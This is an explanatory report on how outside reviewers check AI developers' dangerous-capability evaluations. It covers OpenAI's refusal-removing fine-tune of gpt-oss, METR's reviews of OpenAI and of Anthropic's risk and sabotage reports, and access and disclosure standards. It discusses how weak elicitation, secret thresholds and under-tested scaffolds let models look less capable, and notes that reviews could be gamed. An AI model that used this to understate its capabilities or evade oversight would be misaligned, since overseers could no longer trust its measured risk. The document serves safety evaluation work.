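None of these tests gave an outsider the developer's model, tasks, code and settings together. Time is probably one reason. A tester with two weeks would spend part of them getting the developer's software to run, and would learn nothing about elicitation if the scores matched. METR learned more from its four days with o1-preview than it would have from a re-run. But a re-run can resolve a disagreement like the RE-Bench gap. This one would not have required access before release, because both teams were testing the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on sale, on tasks they both had.

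## Reviews of a developer's methods without re-running its tests

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked three outside parties to review how it had tested the model and recommend improvements. OpenAI then made the changes itself. This kind of review takes much less computing power than a re-run, but the reviewer sees only what the developer provides.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

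Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and train it further. OpenAI could not withdraw the model or add safeguards after its release, so it had to estimate in advance what an attacker could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a strong training system and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

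The ordinary version of the model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so its score would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model beat the approximate expert score of 20%.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned versions with o3, which it had already rated below the "High" threshold in both areas. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the others. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, it scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

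In biology, the comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra biology training but only removed o3's refusals. But if OpenAI had rated o3 too low, the same error would carry over to its rating of gpt-oss. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have under-elicited the model. Their training data was small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, and their scaffolds were basic. They did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They tried three further methods in cybersecurity, but none added more than four points.

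### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had already undergone the same kind of malicious fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, the reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

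The transcripts therefore came from a different model. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss after it received the recommendations, and METR checked the follow-up by reading the published paper. METR had reviewed a plan and a trial run of it. The Frontier Model Forum considers such reviews most valuable early, when a developer can still change the design. The disadvantage is that METR's account mentions no transcripts from the model that OpenAI released.

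OpenAI also set the scope of the review. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, had to improve elicitation or add evaluations, and had to be something OpenAI could do in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that retrained the model for ordinary work and then published the retrained model.

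The 14-day limit is reasonable for a company about to release a model, but it fits the risk poorly because people will be able to improve gpt-oss for years. The limit excluded any method that takes two months to develop, however promising it looked.

### What the review changed

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table shows what became of those six.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
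|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and re-ran all the models |
| Fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA | Added such data |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with a larger budget | Published plots, though METR credits only one |
| State what resources a less well-equipped attacker would have | Defined the assumed attacker in the paper |
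| Report refusals before and after fine-tuning | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for rating a model as High | Did not publish them |

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. An inability claim for a model of similar strength therefore depended heavily on this test. The correction lowered scores, which supported OpenAI's claim, so the reason for it matters, but OpenAI explains it only partly. It re-ran o3 with certain websites blocked, so web access to the answers was probably part of the problem. It also built a new troubleshooting test from procedures that experts had written down from their own work, which were not available online. All the models scored below the expert threshold on this test too, so the claim no longer depended on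 ProtocolQA alone.

In response to the recommendation on training data, OpenAI trained the model on tasks closer to ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues report that the model still fell short of the experts. Re-running the original test with the same settings could not have produced this evidence, because it would have left the training unchanged.

The budget plots are less informative than they seem. For biology, OpenAI varied the number of answers in a majority vote and found no gain. Adding votes doesn't help on a question where the model's most common answer is wrong, so the flat curve is weak evidence about longer reasoning or a better scaffold. For cyber, Wallace and colleagues extended a curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks at least once. They think this would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on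 a live system, but might be feasible for a well-funded one who can practise offline, for example by searching public code for flaws. If each attempt cost $10, roughly what UK AISI's long capture-the-flag runs cost, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, while the attacker in OpenAI's scenario has millions of dollars.

The paper also reports that the cyber model failed by misunderstanding time limits on its tools, struggling to format its commands, and giving up early and guessing. Wallace and colleagues see these as general weaknesses in working as an agent, which more cyber training would not fix. But under METR's elicitation guidelines, some of them would probably count as spurious, since a sentence in the prompt can explain a time limit. A reviewer with the gpt-oss transcripts could have counted how many failures were spurious.

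### Eight recommendations or nine

METR reads OpenAI's model card as adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows 8 implemented. The difference is probably the item on High criteria, in the last row of the table above. OpenAI lists this item as implemented because the company clarified its wording and explained why it kept ProtocolQA. METR calls the item partially addressed and leaves it out of its total.

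This is an inference, because the two documents don't list the recommendations side by side, and their totals don't quite match. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, 12 of them urgent. If METR made 17, the others made only five, and even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six would give only 11 urgent recommendations. At least one recommendation must have been split, merged or labelled differently.

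By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other eleven. It implemented five of the seven on elicitation, but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

OpenAI also turned down three urgent recommendations that are not among METR's six. One was to run all the evaluations with a stronger scaffold, in which the model produces several candidates and picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little gain. Another was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it imperfectly represents real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. ProtocolQA was also the only original test on which o3 was below the experts.

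### A threshold that reviewers could not see

METR asked what a model would have to score for OpenAI to rate it as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process that considers evaluation results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

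The review helped OpenAI estimate the best score that a misuser could get, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare that estimate with the threshold. In OpenAI's published results on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the choice of threshold determines whether all the models pass it or none do. All of them beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts scored when their most common answer to each question counted.

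As a compromise, METR suggests that developers who keep adding new tests could regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. A reviewer could then at least confirm that the developer had not changed the thresholds after seeing the scores.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are very low. The clearest dispute about capability measurement was over the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that it lacked a capability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic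 Risk Report* describes.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. This is a question about elicitation, because respondents had to judge what the model would achieve with a better set-up that nobody had built.

METR found several weaknesses in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, every one of them would have chosen it.
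- Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with those people to clarify what they meant.
- The survey's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that requires stronger protections.
- METR's own trials on developer productivity had made it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately, and it was especially doubtful about their estimates of the upper limits of elicitation for a model they had hardly used.

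METR considered the follow-up a minor issue and saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though METR had only summaries of the conversations. Even gentle follow-up can bias the result if it goes only to people who gave worrying answers, much as re-running only the successful attempts can lower a score but not raise it.

METR also checked Anthropic's summary of the results, which said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five participants never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, so readers could not have found it in the public report.

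METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major research field.

METR wrote that it expected Anthropic to make two revisions in response, stating that one respondent had not answered directly and adding the word "modest" to its description of the scaffold improvements. METR dropped the two related criticisms from an updated version of its review. The revisions make the description of the survey more accurate but add no evidence about the model. During the review, Anthropic had also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and results from internal monitoring. METR found these meaningful but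 still thought it needed outside evidence to call the risk very low.

For later surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, an answer option such as "<1% chance", and a record of how long each person had used the model. These changes would make the survey more informative, but it would still collect opinions about elicitation. Anthropic could test those opinions by giving a small team a few weeks to build the better scaffold.

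METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt more directly with untried scaffolds. It examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Anthropic's published tests did not include very expensive scaffolds, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples. METR thought it plausible that such a scaffold could make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks.

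METR still called the gap minor because the scaffold would be costly and impractical, and because a model that could reliably do hour-long tasks would probably still be far less capable than one that poses a sabotage risk. METR could judge this without building the scaffold, since even a generous guess at the result was well below the level of concern. This reasoning would not work for a model close to that level.

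METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and again agreed that the risk was very low. But METR found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability, evidence that a reviewer does not have before a release.

Anthropic does not have every report reviewed. Its policy is only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request such a review but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

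### When a review can stand in for a re-run

OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it was more productive for outsiders to check its methods and evidence for gpt-oss than to run their own tests. It says large worst-case experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so independent tests would probably not have revealed the worst case. OpenAI hopes to use the same approach wherever access or infrastructure makes direct testing by outsiders impractical.

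The main objection is that a review can leave more demanding elicitation untried. One commentator thought OpenAI's effort was reasonable but low to moderate, and did not accept that the tests ruled out a High rating in biology. METR acknowledged another weakness after reviewing Anthropic's summer 2025 sabotage report. It wrote that it had to assume good-faith answers on many claims, and that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

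The earlier formula for *q*, the chance that a reviewer finds a dangerous set-up if one exists, helps to compare the two positions. In a review, *q* is roughly a product:

*q* = *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the chance that the reviewer thinks of the missing method, *b* is the chance that the developer agrees to try it, and *c* is the chance that the developer carries it out well and reports the result honestly. Suppose these are 60%, 70% and 80%. Then *q* is about 34%, and if nothing turns up, a prior probability of 50% that a dangerous set-up exists falls to about 40%. An outsider who tried the same fine-tuning without the infrastructure might have a *q* of only 15%, which would lower the probability only to about 46%. With these invented numbers, OpenAI is right that the review yields more.

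The infrastructure argument is much weaker for scaffolds. In OpenAI's cyber tests, fine-tuning added little, and the researchers said more elaborate scaffolds would likely bring further gains. A skilled outside team can build a scaffold in days with ordinary access to the model. If the team's *q* were 60%, a failed attempt would lower the probability from 50% to about 29%. OpenAI could have kept the fine-tuning in-house and still let outsiders try to beat its cyber scores.

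Outsiders can also test a fine-tuned model that they could not have trained themselves. SecureBio, for example, evaluated an adversarially fine-tuned version of gpt-oss on its own biology tasks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model without the extra training, but was less reliable than o3. The developer does the expensive training, and the outsider can look for failures in the resulting model. This kind of test does not show whether different training would have produced a stronger model.

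Reviewers who read a developer's methods without re-running its tests are best at catching flaws in test design. The Frontier Model Forum says they can check whether a test measures a dangerous skill or only general knowledge, and whether its difficulty suits the threshold. For example, the threshold for OpenAI's new troubleshooting test is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. That figure depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best scores, so a different group of 12 could easily have produced a different threshold. OpenAI also labels the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA inconsistently, as a consensus score in the model card and as the 80th percentile in the paper. Re-running the model would not reveal either problem.

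The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when the test runs. Transcripts help, because a reader can see a tool crash, but only in the runs the developer shares. A review can also lead the developer to run the missing check, as METR's did with ProtocolQA. But the reviewer has to suspect the right test, and the developer then has to look for its own mistakes.

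Whether the infrastructure argument applies to a same-settings re-run depends on which part of the work the reviewer repeats. Repeating OpenAI's fine-tuning would have been expensive, but running the finished model on 108 ProtocolQA questions would not have been. If a score is near the threshold and the test is cheap to run, there is little reason to rely on a review alone.

Unexplored elicitation also matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. METR could accept leaving a 1,000-sample scaffold untested for Opus 4 because the model was far from dangerous on the relevant measure. For gpt-oss in biology, the comparison model was close to High, the threshold was secret, and nobody could withdraw the weights if the estimate proved wrong. These were reasons for outsiders to do more direct elicitation before the release, even if they had to do it on OpenAI's machines.

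## What developers disclose and what reviewers are given

A reviewer can repeat a developer's evaluation only with the materials the developer used. Proposed standards, audits of published documents and the contract terms that OpenAI has disclosed suggest that outsiders rarely get all of these materials for a dangerous capability evaluation, though nobody seems to have counted how often they do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, the scaffold or the test.

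### What a same-settings re-run needs

The reviewer needs the following materials. If any are missing, the reviewer may be unable to re-run the evaluation, or may get a score that differs from the developer's for reasons nobody can explain.

- Without the exact model version, the reviewer may test a model with different training or safeguards and mistake the effect for a difference in elicitation.
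- Without the tasks and code, the reviewer has to rebuild the test. When OpenAI tested o3 on ProtocolQA, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder, as McCaslin and colleagues note, so anyone who ran the public version would have run an easier test.
- Without the scaffold, the reviewer has to use another one. ARC Prize's two scaffolds gave GPT-6 Astra scores 36 points apart at the same reasoning effort.
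- Without the prompts, the reviewer has to write new ones, and a description such as "step-by-step prompting" fits thousands of different texts.
- Without the sampling settings and budget, the reviewer's software will fill in its own defaults, which may cut off long runs or use a poor temperature.
- Without the grader, the reviewer may mark the same answers differently. If a language model did the marking, the reviewer needs that model, its instructions and the rule for combining repeated marks.
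- Without transcripts, the reviewer can compare only total scores and has no way to find the run or the marking decision that caused a difference.
- Without the helpful-only model, refusals may lower the reviewer's score. The ordinary version is useful too, because training a model to stop refusing can also weaken it. In two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them.
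- Without the developer's fine-tuned variant, the reviewer would have to repeat the training, which takes the original data and often a lot of computing power.

Small losses from several features of a test set-up can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine features, including reasoning, tools and scaffold. If a tester loses 5% of the model's performance on each, about 63% (0.95⁹) remains. If the tester loses 10% on each, about 39% remains. They also estimate that nine successive downgrades would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. This estimate is only illustrative, because they had measurements on the benchmark itself for just three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved a change of model. Multiplying the losses also assumes that they are independent, whereas a good scaffold can partly make up for a weak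 prompt.

### What published reports contain

STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what a developer should publish about a biological or chemical benchmark. They drafted it from a checklist one of them had used to analyse earlier reports, then revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, three of which cover elicitation, and a reader gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

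| Criterion | For half a point, the developer must | For a full point, the developer must also |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name the versions tested, and state whether any was the released one and which safeguards it had | Estimate the difference in capability, if it did not test the released version |
| Safeguards | State which were active in each test and whether testers tried to get round them | Describe how hard the testers tried, or why they did not |
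| Elicitation methods | List the prompting, sampling strategy, tools and scaffold | Describe these in detail, with token or time limits, temperature, any fine-tuning data and, if possible, sample prompts |

A developer can therefore earn half marks on all three criteria without publishing a temperature or a token limit. Even full marks do not require publishing the tasks, code or transcripts. Among other things, the standard calls for one example question with an answer, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and any results under different testing conditions. This is enough for an expert to judge whether the elicitation was serious, and to notice that a developer used a small budget or no tools, but not to repeat the test.

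McCaslin and colleagues set this limit because they did not want developers to publish dangerous details or trade secrets, or to do much more work than a careful evaluation already involves. A developer does not lose marks for leaving out a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement. If the missing details concern elicitation, the statement should cover how rigorous the elicitation was, which would make it a small methodology review for readers.

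The score measures only reporting, so a developer that gave its model one badly written prompt could get full marks by accurately describing the prompt, its origin and the tools the model lacked. That description would still be useful, because a reviewer would know what to try next.

The reports that companies published in 2025 mostly gave reviewers less information. The critic who pointed out the RE-Bench gap between Anthropic and METR read the safety results of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies rarely explained why their scores implied safety. The critic also found that they disclosed too little about elicitation for outsiders to tell how much capability they had missed.

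OpenAI argued that its models were safe partly because they solved too few professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but it did not state what score would have been too high. One of its systems, Deep Research, solved 70% of the tasks without internet access. For its cyber tests on three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did better overall than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the networks. Google DeepMind's biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but published no results.

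Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed much more often. It later reported results from single attempts. A reviewer who re-ran the later test with the same settings would have confirmed a score that was too low by Anthropic's earlier reasoning.

The critic chose the examples to make a point and said that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The criticism therefore shows that several reports had serious gaps, but not how common such gaps were.

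The closest evidence on how often evaluators report all their settings comes from academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a scholarly database for papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming and science. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 qualified, and 4,766 of those had machine-readable full text. A language model extracted the settings that each paper reported. Gringras and Salahshoor could determine which settings applied for 3,052 papers, of which 36 (1.2%) reported all of them. The share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from 2026.

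Papers reported some settings much more often than others. About 72% described how the model was prompted, but only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had access to them. Only 18.4% gave the date of the test, which matters because companies update the models on their servers, sometimes under the same name. In programming, where researchers are used to sharing code, 2.4% of papers reported every applicable setting, compared with none of the 705 papers in education.

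These figures do not apply directly to developers' safety reports. Most of the papers are not about dangerous capabilities, many used an ordinary chat product, and some may have put their settings in a code repository. A developer also has records that an academic customer does not, such as the exact model version. But the audit shows that people rarely write down a full set-up when nobody requires it.

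### What companies have promised

A company might give reviewers more than it publishes, so its written policy is also worth checking. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, with a quotation and a reason for each score. Four of the criteria directly concern elicitation and outside checks. The first column below shows the score for how well the company justifies that its elicitation matches what attackers could do, and the second shows the score for how well it allows for later improvements, such as better scaffolds or fine-tuning.

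| Company | Matches attackers' elicitation | Allows for later improvements | Outsiders vet the test plan | Outsiders replicate the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
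| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scores highest on elicitation but gets 25% for letting anyone repeat its tests. The median company scores 37.5% on matching attackers and 10% on replication. Several companies can evidently describe good elicitation in writing, but few promise that an outsider will check whether they did it. Even Anthropic, which scores 50% on replication, can decide against the outside involvement that earned it that score.

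The scores measure only what a company wrote, so a company could score 0% and still let an outside team re-run all its evaluations, or score 90% and skip steps before a deadline. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring required judgement. The scores date from 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework.

Written promises are becoming more important because regulators can refer to them. According to the same study, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company whose framework does not promise replication would not violate it by refusing a reviewer's request for one.

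### Three levels of access

The EU's voluntary code for AI developers goes further than the companies' frameworks. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interpretation that distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, then combines them into three levels.

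At Access Level 1, the evaluator gets basic information and black-box access, so they can send the model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, which lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it on their own data. At Access Level 3, the evaluator has white-box access and can examine and change the model's internal state and choose the fine-tuning objective.

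The code describes three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. A company that follows best practice does not necessarily comply. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards, in order, to their three access levels, and treat Access Level 1 as the minimum. They worked from public information about what companies have provided, and acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

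The levels rank access by how far the evaluator can see into the model. That order suits independent re-elicitation, where fine-tuning is one of the most powerful methods, but it is a poor fit for re-running a test with the same settings. A reviewer repeating a capture-the-flag test only has to send prompts to the right version of the model, but lacks information about the test. Charnock and colleagues place most of that information at the higher levels.

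| What a re-run needs | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, earlier versions, the model's raw reasoning | 1 |
| System prompt and the tools available to the model | 1 |
| Detailed description of how the developer ran its evaluations | 2 |
| Sampling settings, and the ability to change them | 2 |
| Design of the scaffold | 3 |
| Full internal evaluation reports and transcripts | 3 |
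| Test code and grader | Not listed at any level |

So a company could give a reviewer a helpful-only model, turn off its safety filters and meet the proposed minimum, yet leave the reviewer unable to repeat any agent test as the company ran it. The EU code lists test sets and past results among the things evaluation teams should receive where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues stress that a company can choose different access levels for the model and for information. For a re-run, the sensible combination would be Level 1 access to the model with Level 3 information about the tests.

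They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and for models that pose little risk, and Level 3 when a model is much more capable than its predecessors or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. This has the same weakness as saving thorough outside tests for models near a threshold. Weak elicitation would make a model look less risky, so reviewers would get the level of access least able to reveal the weak elicitation. When a developer justifies release by claiming that a model lacks a capability, the decision also depends on the evaluation, so Level 3 would apply however low the score.

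### What deeper access adds

Some grey-box access would make tests more precise without revealing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator could read the probability of the correct letter directly instead of estimating it by asking the question dozens of times.

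How much this helps depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Let *R* be the reasoning that the model writes, and *p*(*R*) the probability that it then gives the right answer. The variance of a single marked answer has two parts:

variance = Var[*p*(*R*)] + E[*p*(*R*)(1 − *p*(*R*))].

The first part comes from differences between samples of reasoning, and the second from the random choice of the final answer. An evaluator who averages *p*(*R*) instead of counting right answers removes the second part. If the model answers immediately, there is no reasoning to vary, so one query gives the probability almost exactly. If the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, *p*(*R*) is always near 0 or 1 and the second part is tiny. Log-probabilities therefore help most with biology quizzes on models that answer without reasoning, and little with long agent tasks, which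 have no single answer token.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and an organisation that tests several companies' models might accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can control most of these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms, activity logs and a staff member to support the evaluators. They argue that Level 2 is clearly feasible because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. They class it as the state of the art because companies have at various times allowed outsiders to fine-tune models, change sampling settings or see log-probabilities.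 They know of no case in which a company has given outside evaluators white-box access to a model whose weights it keeps private.

An on-site re-run would need even less trust, because the company would not have to send its scaffold anywhere. The reviewer could sit at the company's computers, inspect the configuration files, start the run and leave with only the scores and a list of settings. The reviewer would have to confirm that the code they were shown had produced the published score, for example by comparing its date and version number with the log of the original run.

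### How long reviewers get

The EU code treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. A reviewer might spend one or two of those weeks getting the developer's test to run and repeating it, which would leave two or three for elicitation.

When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, the published access periods for outside evaluators were about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and, for Apollo Research and UK AISI, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests, so these periods would fall short even of the proposed minimum level. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but not to test a model before release.

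If reviewers get more time, the developer may still be training the model while they work, and after four weeks the version under test may differ noticeably from the one the company releases. Companies could solve this by keeping a frozen copy of each version that produced a published score and letting reviewers use it after the release. Charnock and colleagues consider such stable access important for independent replication. Reviewers could also then do the re-run after the release and spend the limited time before it on elicitation.

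### What the contract allows a reviewer to publish

A reviewer who finds a gap also has to be able to report it. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their results in research and academic publications for non-commercial purposes if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. The agreement treats OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and anything testers discover by using them as confidential. Its terms are confidential too, so a tester could not have published them without OpenAI's consent.

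OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among those that testers published after such a review. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those two reasons for refusing approval. SaferAI researchers checked all twelve companies' frameworks for a commitment not to interfere with outside findings, and every company scored 0%.

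Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets. It also exempts non-commercial research results obtained from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. A tester under those terms could repeat its work on the public model after release and publish without approval. The exemption does not cover helpful-only models, early versions or fine-tuned variants, because OpenAI never releases them to the public, though they are often the versions that matter most to an inability claim.

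A right of approval affects how readers should interpret a missing report. Suppose an outside team has a 30% chance of beating the developer's score. A team that fails to beat it publishes 90% of the time, while a team that succeeds publishes only 60% of the time, because approval takes longer or the two sides argue over details. If readers know that a test took place and no report appears, the chance that the team beat the score rises from 30% to about 63%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's post does not give a refusal rate. Readers can make this inference only if they know about the test, so developers and testers could announce each one before it starts. They could also agree in advance that the tester may always publish a few facts, such as both scores, the threshold and the materials the tester received.

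Sometimes a tester gets only the developer's word about how their results compare. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, because staff might later expose a lie. But it can be true even when the elicitation gap is large. If the threshold is 20 of 40 tasks, and the model solves 10 in the developer's tests and 15 in the tester's, both sides can honestly say they reached the same conclusion without telling readers that the tester raised the score by half.

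By default, OpenAI gives outside testers the models it intends to release. It provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models or non-public information, when it thinks an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, testers in cyber security and biology could use versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also shared selected results from its own tests, which let testers see roughly how their scores compared. It did not list its scaffolds, code or transcripts among the things it shared for these evaluations, though it did share transcripts for the gpt-oss methodology review.

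OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors, including METR, decline the money. Those who accept may still hope for another contract, which gives them a mild reason to avoid disputes over scores. This incentive would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose and paid the reviewers.

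### The reviewer's own secrets

Reviewers also need confidentiality. An outside team that has spent months writing tasks does not want the developer to see them, because the developer could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test useless as a measure of capability. But when the developer hosts the model, every prompt passes through its computers.

OpenAI says it offers "zero-data retention" where testers need it, meaning it does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Testers have to trust OpenAI to do this. Researchers have proposed technical alternatives, including secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its owner cannot read. An enclave could hold the developer's model and the tester's tasks together and release only the score. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools are still cumbersome, since enclaves,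 for instance, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

A same-settings re-run uses the developer's tasks, so the developer has to disclose its test to the reviewer, who does not have to reveal anything. In an open-ended test, the reviewer has more to protect and the developer can keep its methods private. That may be one reason companies have found it easier to invite outsiders to run new tests than to let them repeat old ones.

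Disputed results are harder to settle when the reviewer's tasks are private. If a reviewer reports that a model passed a dangerous-capability test, the developer will want to check the transcripts for cheating, but the transcripts contain the tasks. The reviewer can release only the transcripts of the few decisive successes, or ask a government institute to read the transcripts and report whether the successes were genuine. Disputes are easier to settle when the reviewer independently re-elicits the model on the developer's own tasks, because the reviewer can then share every transcript. Only the scaffold is left to protect, and the developer would need it anyway to repeat its risk assessment with the stronger set-up.
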